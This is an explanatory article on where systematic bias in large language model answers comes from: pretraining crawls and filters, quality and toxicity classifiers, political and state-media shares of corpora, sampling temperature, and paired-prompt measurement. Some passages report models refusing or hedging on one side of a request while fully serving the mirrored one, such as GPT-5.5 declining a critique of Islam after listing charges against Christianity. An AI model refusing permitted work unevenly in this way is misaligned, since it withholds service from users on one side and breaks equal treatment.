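# Sources of systematic bias in large language model outputs: pretraining data, content filtering and prompt framing

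## What bias means here and how a deployed model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and now write many search summaries and draft documents. Their answers vary from run to run, but some of the differences follow a consistent pattern. A model may describe one party more warmly than its rival, criticise one religion at length but decline to criticise another, or assume that a doctor is a man. Bias is a repeatable shift of this kind, and slant is bias that favours one side of a political dispute. Bias can come from imbalances in the text the model learned from, from the filters and refusal rules its provider adds, and from the wording and context of the prompt.

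### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone types "Should my country introduce a carbon tax?" into a chatbot. The application places a system prompt before the question, containing instructions from the provider or whoever built the application, which the user usually cannot see. It may also add earlier turns of the conversation, stored notes about the user, or pages from a web search. The model computes its answer from all of this text together.

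An input filter may check a question before it reaches the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. One such component can detect and block unwanted messages. The carbon tax question will normally pass, but a question about a candidate in a current election may be blocked.

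Whatever passes reaches the model as tokens, chunks of text that are mostly whole words or parts of words. For every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them, the model computes the probability that it comes next. The software draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation until it draws a token that marks the end. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives an example: after "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men". A setting called temperature, τ, reshapes these probabilities before the draw:

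$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares each probability before rescaling, so the probability ratio of "women" to "men" grows from 1.2 to 1.44. A program that always takes the most probable token will choose "women" every time, however small its lead. A small imbalance in the learned probabilities can therefore become larger in the text.

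An output filter may then check the answer and replace it with a stock phrase. Most audits query the model through its API, or programming interface, which can bypass some of these steps, so an audit may test something other than what the public uses. When Anthropic, Claude's developer, compared six models for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it ran the Claude models, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any.

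The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model goes through a corpus of trillions of tokens and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 8% gives a loss of about 2.5, and a probability of 80% gives only 0.22. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. Over the whole corpus, these adjustments move the probabilities towards the patterns of the text. This is the first source of bias, because phrases and associations that are common in the corpus become probable in the output. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. For example, it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

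Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example dialogues; OpenAI's early InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators. Raters then rank alternative answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. If the examples or rankings favor declining a topic, the model learns to refuse it. This acts as a content filter inside the model, alongside any separate classifier at the input or output. Post-training can also shift a model's opinions without causing refusals. Barolo notes that post-training amplifies liberal leanings that were already present, since it builds in the raters' preferences.

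Prompt framing enters last, when someone uses the model, through the user's wording and the text the application adds. The sources therefore change at very different speeds. A developer fixes the corpus before a training run but can rewrite a system prompt at any time, and a user can rephrase a question in seconds.

### Bias as a difference between averages

Let *s* be a rule that turns an answer into a number, for instance 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Bias is then the difference in average score between two conditions:

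$$\Delta = E[s(\text{answer}) \mid \text{condition A}] - E[s(\text{answer}) \mid \text{condition B}]$$

E stands for the average over very many runs. The two conditions are often paired prompts that differ in only one feature, such as the side they ask the model to argue for. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, computes a gap of this form. It scores refusals and hedging in the answers to a "pro" and a "con" request on the same topic, then subtracts the pro score from the con score. A positive gap means that the con request met with more refusals or hedging.

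The averages matter because single answers can mislead. If a model refuses 5% of political requests, whichever side they come from, it has a 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, chance of refusing exactly one of the two requests in any pair. Those pairs will look lopsided even though Δ is zero. With 150 independent pairs, the measured gap has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of three points could easily be chance. With 1,350 pairs, the number in Anthropic's test, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, and the same gap would be hard to explain as chance. Pairs on the same topic are not fully independent, so the actual standard errors are somewhat larger. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) use "bias" more loosely in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, where they write that a model neutral "in expectation" could still be biased in specific instances. Under the definition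 above, such an instance is random variation.

An average can also hide bias. A model that leans left on guns and equally far right on policing has a Δ of zero across the two topics combined. This happens to some degree in practice. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok's default answers leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

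Bias also differs from plain error. A model that gets the dates of laws wrong equally often for both parties is unreliable, but its errors amount to bias only if they flatter one party more than the other. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) points out that one-sided framing and selective evidence can slant an answer even when every individual fact in it is correct.

The result also depends on the choice of *s*. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a post-trained model gave balanced answers that presented multiple views on all 84 open-ended political prompts, whereas studies that force models to agree or disagree with statements tend to find a left lean. The paper suggests that the forced format may create the lean. At the least, the two methods measure different behaviour.

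### Three baselines and a question that divides them

Δ has no meaning until condition B, the baseline, is specified. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) call this baseline the silent "relative to" in every claim of bias. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models gave no working definition of bias. Most claims of bias use one of three baselines.

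Under equal treatment, both conditions are answers from the same model, and opposing sides should get the same depth, tone and willingness to help. Anthropic trains and tests Claude against this standard. Under factual accuracy, condition B is the answer that the evidence supports. Under population match, condition B is a group of people, and the model's answers to survey questions should be distributed like theirs. Changing only the population, for example from a country's adults to the product's users or the whole world, can reverse the result. Stray and colleagues observe that nobody argues that the distribution of public opinion, or the zero point of a political test, is itself neutral.

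The baselines conflict on a question like "Is climate change occurring?" A model that always answers yes is unbiased by the standard of accuracy. But if, say, 75% of adults in a country answer yes, the model is 25 points away from the population. It also fails on equal treatment if, when asked, it writes a forceful essay for the yes side and a hedged one for the no side. If the model instead answered no a quarter of the time, it would match the population but misinform a quarter of its users. If it presented both cases as equally strong, it could be accused of "both-sidesism", which Fisher and colleagues describe as lending weak views a validity they lack.

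More careful studies therefore match the standard to the question. Stray and colleagues restrict their study to questions of value, such as whether to favour carbon taxes. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news answers, has different rules for different kinds of prompt. A model should carry out a request to argue one side, correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting, and give a balanced answer to a normative question. Even the carbon tax question has factual parts, such as how a tax affects emissions, where the standard is still accuracy.

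### Whether a model can be neutral

Some scholars think it is a mistake to seek an unbiased model at all. Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since the moderate views between left and right are political positions too. Silence is not neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to check, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts a similar, older argument from the political philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. He held that no institution could satisfy all three together, and thought neutrality of effect plainly impossible.

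Murray-Rust and colleagues conclude that developers should stop promising neutrality and declare a position. They argue that a model's output always reflects a particular corpus, particular raters, a particular company's rules and a particular prompt. Even a model that its vendor presents as neutral therefore has a position, though an unacknowledged one. They worry that people trust such a model more than they should and find its position harder to contest than a stated one.

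Unequal treatment can be measured without a neutral point. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as inconsistency, not as having strong views. By this definition, a person who hates cats is not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. In the paper's leading example, GPT-5.5 answered a request to criticise Christianity with ten numbered charges, from institutional abuse to political authoritarianism. Given the same request about Islam, it declined a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of certain doctrines, movements and practices. Readers can see this difference without knowing the correct opinion of either religion. One pair of answers proves little, but the same asymmetry recurred across dozens of topics.

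This reply works, within limits. Someone still has to choose the pairs, and a critic could dispute Phan and colleagues' decision to match Obama with Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. A model that hedges every answer would also look perfectly consistent while being useless, so they score helpfulness separately. Finally, correcting a model still requires a neutral point. To train a more consistent model, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer for each topic and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them.

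The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that bias can be measured in limited settings, but object that open conversation offers no counterfactual answer to compare with. Paired prompts supply one when a request has a plausible mirror image. The objection still holds where there is none, as with a poem or a long personal exchange. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

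Stray and colleagues let the people who disagree judge which answer is neutral. They first keep only the answers that could not gain approval on one side of an issue without losing it on the other. Among these, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the approval it receives from each side. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 contested issues, and on every issue some answer won high approval from both sides. Answers with a short paragraph for each side did best. The gap in approval between the sides averaged under 5%, and the loss in approval compared with an answer that simply agreed with the reader was under 10%. This shows that answers to questions of value can be acceptable to both sides, at least in the United States. It does not refute the philosophical objection, because someone still has to choose approval from both sides as the standard.

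### Harm in description and harm in distribution

Much bias is unrelated to party politics, and its effects are of two kinds. Representational harm concerns how a model describes groups. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, counts negative portrayals as representational harm, along with incomplete coverage, such as text that ignores non-binary people. Allocative harm concerns who gets what, for example when a model helps to screen job applicants, assess loans or prioritise patients.

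The same formula applies to both classes of harm, with a different *s* for each. For representational harm, *s* might record whether a story about a doctor uses "he", and for allocative harm, whether an applicant reaches the shortlist. A model can write stereotyped stories and still rank identical CVs equally, or the reverse, so testing for one harm does not replace testing for the other. Refusals can cause both kinds of harm. A model that helps one side's campaigners but refuses to help the other's withholds a service, regardless of what the refusal implies about them. Fisher and colleagues give a graver case, in which a refusal keeps members of a minority from learning their rights.

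## What pretraining text contains and how it is counted

Most of the text in a pretraining corpus comes from the public web, and much of that comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the web since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive. Its June 2026 archive holds 2.10 billion pages. Before training, developers use software to extract the text, sort it by language, remove copies, discard pages that look worthless or toxic, and mix the rest with other collections in chosen proportions. Each step keeps some writers' text and drops that of others, usually for reasons unrelated to politics.

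### From the crawl to the corpus

A crawler starts from a list of known web addresses and follows links from page to page. It tends to miss sites that nobody links to, and it skips sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away. To find more text in languages other than English, Common Crawl asks speakers of those languages to send in addresses, which it adds to the starting list.

English is still the dominant language, but its share depends on the unit counted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the make-up of Common Crawl's archives, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of text. In August 2026, 35.9% of these pages were in English only, 25.0% combined English with another language, 37.3% contained no English, and 1.7% had no recorded language. English's share is therefore 36% or 61%, depending on whether the mixed pages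 are counted as English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% in the same month, followed by Spanish at 6.0%, but it counts sites instead of pages, so a blog with ten pages counts as much as a newspaper with a million. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* reports that 15% of sites are multilingual, with five languages each on average. Models learn from tokens, so neither the page count nor the site count exactly measures how much of each language a model reads.

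Next, a detector estimates how likely it is that a page is in a given language, and the developer discards pages below a threshold. Detection errors matter little for large languages. In *Infini-News* (2026), two detectors classified the same 1.36 billion news articles and labeled 506.8 million and 521.3 million as English, a difference of 3%. For small languages, especially African and Indo-Aryan ones, one detector tended to find more articles than the other. When a detector assigns an article to the wrong language, the correct language loses that article, which matters more for small languages because they have so few. Detectors are also hard to test on small languages. *CommonLID* (2026), a benchmark of web text in 109 languages that Common Crawl built with language communities, has 28,224 lines of Malay but only 62 of Kikuyu.

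The third step removes duplicate text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model of 34 European languages. One program deletes repeated lines, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. Another splits each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences and deletes the paragraph if more than half of them have appeared before. If more than half of a document's paragraphs are duplicates, the whole document is removed. Text that many sites reprint, such as agency reports and press releases, therefore makes up a smaller share of the training data.

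How much weight a repeated text loses when copies are removed depends on where the program looks for them. The FineWeb corpora, large collections of filtered web text, have copies removed within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online for years can enter the training text several times. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from these corpora. Removing copies across the whole corpus would have left 58 million.

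Rules for quality come next. For instance, Tilde's program drops documents with fewer than 50 words and those in which digits make up more than 11% of the characters. Such rules remove most of the web's text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) applied three common cleaning rules separately, and they left 28%, 45% and 50% of the tokens. A fuller set, modelled on the rules behind the RefinedWeb corpus, left 13%. The paper also found pretraining surprisingly resilient to low-quality text, which suggests that developers could keep more of it.

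### Whose text the filters remove

The classic example of a crude filter is the one used for C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl and described in 2020. They removed every page that contained any term from a list of mostly sexual words. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that such blocklists also remove non-pornographic text by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts and identities.

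Developers typically train a quality classifier to tell a reference text such as Wikipedia from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble the reference. The classifier learns the style and subjects of whoever wrote the reference. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that classifiers trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of pages popular on Reddit, favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

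Newer corpora have the same problem. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores each Somali page by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. The paper reports that this lowers the scores of news pages with many Somali names, presumably because few of those names appear in the sample. Training on the resulting corpus would expose a model to less text about Somalia's politicians and towns, although nobody set out to remove it.

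Stranisci and colleagues tested four filters on sentences from 102,727 English web documents. The filters were C4's blocklist, a list of slurs, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%.

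The comparison includes only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so these percentages show which filter flagged them, not how often text about a group is removed from a corpus. If the slur list and the classifiers rarely flag sentences about Central Americans, C4's list must account for almost all the flagged sentences about them, even if the filters flag few such sentences overall.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged, such as one from a review that mentions an African-American drag queen. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the true rate of mistaken removals may be lower, but it would have to be much lower for these filters to seem precise.

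### The mixture, and text by other models

Finally, the developer decides how much of each collection to train the model on. Tilde had 397.4 billion tokens of English and 9.8 billion of Latvian. It repeated the Latvian text about 2.35 times, to 22.9 billion tokens, and treated other small languages similarly. English makes up about 20% of the resulting 2 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 50% for EuroLLM, another European model. Tilde also varied the mixture during training. The first 150 billion and last 500 billion tokens draw on the languages evenly, while the 1.35 trillion in between follow a more natural distribution. A drawback of repetition is that it adds Latvian tokens without adding Latvian authors.

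Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share is 32.8% for pages only in English, the language in which filters have the most text to choose from, and 17.0% for pages without English. It is also higher on .com domains (29.5%) than on .gov domains (5.8%). A model trained on a recent crawl therefore learns partly from the output of earlier models, including any biases in that output.

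### Counting left and right

None of this shows how much of a corpus is political, or which way the political part leans. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured both for three open models whose corpora do not overlap: OLMo 3 (trained on Dolma 3), Falcon 2 (RefinedWeb) and Pythia (the Pile). For OLMo 3, they could also examine the post-training data.

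The corpora are too large to read in full, so they used reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform sample in a single pass. The program first fills the sample with *N* documents. When document number *k* arrives, the program accepts it with probability *N*/*k* and lets it replace a randomly chosen document in the sample. A document that is already there survives this step with probability

$$1-\frac{N}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{N}=\frac{k-1}{k}$$

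Before the step, each earlier document was in the sample with probability *N*/(*k* − 1), so afterwards its probability is *N*/*k*, the same as for the new document. At the end, every document is equally likely to be in the sample. Ceron and colleagues set *N* to 500,000 for Dolma 3 and 200,000 for the other pretraining corpora, leaving out code and mathematics. They then removed documents that were not in English.

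Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left, neutral or right. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one label was left and the other was right, the document got Gemma's label. This rule catches more political text than either model alone. On a test set of news articles, Qwen found 51% of the left-leaning articles, Gemma found 50%, and the two combined found 59%.

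| Training data | Stage | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| Example dialogues | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, later post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

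All five collections contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, but only a few per cent of documents lean either way. In Dolma 3, about 94% are neutral, a label that covers both centrist and non-political texts. A separate analysis of neutral documents found mostly chat, programming, arithmetic, medicine and similar subjects. Still, the remaining 6% is a lot of political text if those documents are of average length, because the corpus contains trillions of tokens.

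The fine-tuning data's ratio of 6.28 comes from 3,289 left-leaning documents and only 523 right-leaning ones in the sample. Many of these political documents are assistant replies about stereotypes, inclusion and harmful requests. The high ratio may therefore come partly from safety training, which teaches an assistant to answer prejudiced requests with a plea for respect, rather than from partisan essays.

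These ratios are measured against an even split, which Ceron and colleagues do not claim is the right target. "Left" and "right" are also American categories here, since the classifier's prompt describes them in terms of Democratic and Republican views. The prompt lists "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. Because "estate tax" is the tax's legal name, the classifier could label a dry legal text as left-leaning.

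Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also differ somewhat in their topics. Both discuss the federal government, climate protection and China, but racial and sexual minorities, affordable housing and renewable energy are more typical of left-leaning documents, while taxation, gun laws and Christianity are more typical of right-leaning ones. A left-to-right ratio for the whole corpus therefore cannot show which group makes up more of the text on any one issue.

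A second classifier therefore labelled the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. These positions were very similar across the pretraining corpora, with an average correlation of 0.96, even though developers had filtered the corpora differently. Filtering changed how strongly the text leaned on some issues, but not the direction. The models' positions also correlate with those in their training data, but this does not prove that one causes the other.

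### How classifier errors change the ratio

The intervals in the table account only for sampling error, not for the classifier's errors, which are larger. On the news articles, the classifier found 59% of the left-leaning texts and 75% of the right-leaning ones (recall). Of the articles it classed as left-leaning, 83% were left-leaning, and of those it classed as right-leaning, 80% were right-leaning (precision).

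Precision times the number of documents classed as left gives the number classed correctly. Recall times the true number of left-leaning documents gives the same quantity. So the true share can be worked out:

$$\text{true share}=\text{measured share}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For Dolma 3, this gives about 5.4% left-leaning text (3.84% × 0.83 / 0.59) and about 2.3% right-leaning text (2.17% × 0.80 / 0.75). The left-to-right ratio rises from 1.77 to about 2.3. On these figures, the raw count understates the imbalance because the classifier misses left-leaning text more often than right-leaning text.

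This is a rough check, because precision depends on how common each class is. The news test set contained 1,148 left-leaning, 1,148 neutral and 627 right-leaning articles. The precision and recall figures imply that the classifier wrongly labelled about 139 of the 1,775 neutral and right-leaning articles as left, or 7.8%. At the same error rate, it would wrongly label more than 7% of all documents in Dolma 3 as left. It labelled only 3.84% as left, including any mistakes. Its error rate must therefore be lower on ordinary web pages than on news, which makes sense, because a recipe is easier to recognise as neutral than a report on Congress.

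But even a low error rate matters when 94% of the documents are neutral. Suppose the classifier mislabels one neutral document in a hundred as left and none as right. Then about 0.94 of the 3.84 percentage points labeled left are errors, and correcting for them lowers the left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 1.3.

Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on documents from Dolma itself, where it found 81% of the left-leaning and 89% of the right-leaning texts, with precision of 97% and 85%. The same correction would give a ratio of about 2.2. However, this test set contained no neutral documents, so it could not show how often the classifier mislabels them as left- or right-leaning, the one error that might lower the ratio. For AI text, Visokay and colleagues could estimate such false alarms from pages published before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed. To estimate them for political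 leaning, someone would have to label a large random sample of Dolma 3 by hand, including neutral documents.

As another check, Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to 94 American news outlets with known political leanings. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matched documents in Dolma 3 and 85.9% in RefinedWeb. This is weaker support than it appears, because they counted only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, and 74 of the 94 outlets lean left. If every outlet had contributed equally, the left's share would have been 79%. The imbalance recurs in every collection, so its direction is fairly secure, but its size remains uncertain.

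### State media in small languages

The labels left and right are of little use for describing a conflict between governments. Li and colleagues counted a different kind of political text, articles from state media, which range from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government mouthpieces such as Russia's RT. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control, and searched FineWeb for pages from those outlets' web addresses. They grouped the database's seven levels of control into two categories, controlled and independent.

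State media supply only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages in each crawl. The share is also low in Chinese (0.2%) and Russian (1.0%) because those languages have so much other text. It is much higher in smaller languages.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of these from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
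| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

About a tenth of all Uyghur pages therefore come from controlled outlets. The label covers outlets controlled by any government, not only China's, and since 2025 the database has also listed the American agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled. A developer who repeats a small language's text to make up for its scarcity also repeats these outlets' articles. Their share is probably higher on political subjects, since the percentages count every kind of web page, including shops and song lyrics. Li and colleagues did not calculate the share among news pages.

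Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Some of this increase comes from applying the 2025 ratings to every year, but with the 2022 ratings the share still rises from 33% to 82%. The number of controlled pages more than doubled around 2016. From late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. Publishers who do this to keep their journalism from AI companies also increase the corpus share of outlets that allow crawling.

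### Whether to filter out propaganda

Tilde's developers first removed web domains that European authorities had banned for spreading propaganda or disinformation, using lists such as the one from Latvia's media regulator. They still found "strong anti-Western pro-Russian sentiment" and propaganda against Ukraine in the remaining Russian text. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

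There is a good case for filtering the crawl. Russia has more pages in the non-English part of Li and colleagues' dataset than any other country, and all of them come from controlled outlets. State media publish in bulk and rarely charge readers, while many independent publishers block crawlers, so an unfiltered crawl is not a neutral sample either. Filtering also left Tilde with plenty of Russian text, 77.5 billion tokens.

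The objection is that removing a topic cluster removes every point of view in it. A cluster about the war contains the Kremlin's version, but also reports by exiled Russian journalists and posts by Russians who oppose the invasion. A cluster about LGBT subjects includes what gay Russians write about themselves, so filtering by topic has the same flaw as C4's blocklist, which filtered by word. Tilde's filter seems to have reached well beyond official outlets. State media account for about 1% of Russian pages in FineWeb-2, one of Tilde's sources, yet Tilde removed 5%. The gap is wide, although the two figures come from different collections and propaganda also appears on private sites.

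Tilde also treated languages unequally. Its model covers Serbian and Hungarian, in which state-controlled media publish a great deal, but the developers describe a topic filter only for Russian. The war and the bans may have been good reasons to start with Russian. By the standard of equal treatment, the choice is still political, and users cannot see it unless they read the paper.

The list of banned domains is easier to defend than deleting topics because it targets publishers rather than subjects, and anyone can inspect it and dispute an entry. A classifier that judged each document's position would be more selective than either, but it would make the same kinds of errors that affect the count of left-leaning and right-leaning text. Tilde's benchmarks test grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they don't measure whether the filter changed what the model writes about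 the war. To find out, Tilde could train two smaller models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, and ask both the same questions in Russian.

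## How the balance of the training text becomes a slant in the answers

Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the proportions of its corpus because the loss is lowest when the two match. If most texts on a subject take one side, most of the model's continuations will too, and common sampling settings can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. The mathematics is simple, but it is harder to establish how closely deployed models follow it.

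### Why prediction copies proportions

Let *c* be a context, meaning the tokens so far, and *x* a possible next token. In the corpus, *x* follows *c* in a proportion *p*(*x* | *c*) of cases, and the model gives it the probability *q*(*x* | *c*). The average loss over the whole corpus, called the cross-entropy, is

$$L(q)=-\sum_c p(c)\sum_x p(x\mid c)\,\log q(x\mid c)$$

where *p*(*c*) is the frequency of the context. For any one context, the inner sum has two parts:

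$$-\sum_x p\log q \;=\; -\sum_x p\log p \;+\; \sum_x p\log\frac{p}{q}$$

Training cannot change the first part, which depends only on the corpus. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus's conditional distribution, the proportions in which different tokens follow that context.

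Suppose that 75% of the texts containing "A carbon tax is" continue with "necessary" and 25% with "harmful". If *q* is the model's probability for "necessary", the loss for this context is −0.75 log *q* − 0.25 log(1 − *q*). It is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, falls to 0.56 at *q* = 0.75 and rises to 1.16 at *q* = 0.99, because the loss is then very high in the quarter of cases where "harmful" follows. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at exactly *q* = 0.75. The loss does not depend on whether a continuation is true, so a model learns a popular error in the same way as a popular opinion.

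This result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution. In practice, most prompts longer than a few words are new, and the model has to estimate the probabilities from similar contexts. Its answers therefore depend mainly on the balance among similar texts. The recipes and product pages in Dolma 3 hardly affect how OLMo 3 completes a sentence about carbon taxes, even though they far outnumber political texts. Similarity also depends on language. A question in Chinese resembles Chinese text more than English text, so the answer should depend more on what people have published in Chinese.

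### How sampling enlarges a majority

Sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the learned proportions, so 75% of the continuations contain "necessary". A temperature of τ raises the odds to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.5, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, so 90% of the continuations contain "necessary".

| Majority's share in the text | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share when always taking the likeliest token |
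|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

The table assumes that each view corresponds to one token. In real text, people can express a view in many ways, and this can reverse the outcome. Suppose the majority's texts begin in ten different ways, each with a probability of 7.5%, while the minority's all begin with the same official phrase, at 25%. The official phrase is now the most likely continuation, so a program that always takes the most likely token produces the minority view every time. At τ = 0.5, the minority view's share is 0.25² / (0.25² + 10 × 0.075²), or 53%. Writers who repeat set phrases, as state media often do, can thus outweigh a larger number who each use their own words.

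### Eight policy issues in the data and in the answers

Ceron and colleagues counted left-leaning and right-leaning documents in the corpora of three open models and compared the positions in those documents with the models' answers. They used 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week.

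Because a model's answer can change with the wording, the researchers wrote six versions of each statement: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined each version with 12 different instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They sampled at a temperature of 1, so the settings did not inflate the share of any majority answer.

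Each statement counts for or against one or more of eight policies, such as expanded social welfare or restrictive migration policy. A model's stance on a policy is its average response to the relevant statements, from −1 for constant opposition to 1 for constant support. GPT-5.4 mini labelled the position of each training document, and the data's stance on a policy is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* is the number that oppose it. For each pairing of a model with its data, *r* is the correlation between their stances across the eight policies.

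| Model | Training data | *r* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base | Dolmino 3, used late in pretraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon 2, base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia, base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuned | Example dialogues | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, preference-trained | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
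| OLMo 3, final assistant | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The average is 0.88. Two of the three base models already match their corpora closely, so their match does not depend on post-training. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its correlation is not statistically significant. Most of the models favoured social welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and opposed free-market economics and restrictive migration. Law and order had the weakest signal in most of the data and in most of the models' answers, as expected if models copy proportions.

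However, eight issues is a small sample, and the interval for Falcon 2 runs from a moderate correlation to an almost perfect one. Five of the seven results in the average also come from the OLMo 3 family, with one each from Falcon 2 and Pythia, so the seven are not all independent.

A correlation also does not measure whether a model copies proportions. *r* would be 1 if the model's stance on every policy were exactly half as strong as that of its data, or if its support for every policy were higher than the data's by the same amount. The eight policies are mostly ones that either the left or the right typically supports, so any two left-leaning sources will correlate strongly across them. A model's answers would probably correlate even with a social democratic manifesto that was not in its corpus.

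The corpora are also too similar for us to tell which one shaped a model. If two corpora correlate at 0.96, the average for these, and a model correlates at 0.88 with one of them, its correlation with the other must lie between 0.71 and 0.98. Falcon 2's match with RefinedWeb may therefore reflect English web text in general. Establishing a cause requires changing the training text and checking whether the model's answers differ.

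### Chinese state media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, reports six linked studies. The researchers examined what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

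They first looked for this material among the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. A program compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state-coordinated articles and counted a match at a cosine similarity of 0.2 or more. Two documents of equal length reach this threshold if they share about a fifth of their sequences. When two research assistants read pairs just above the threshold, one saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

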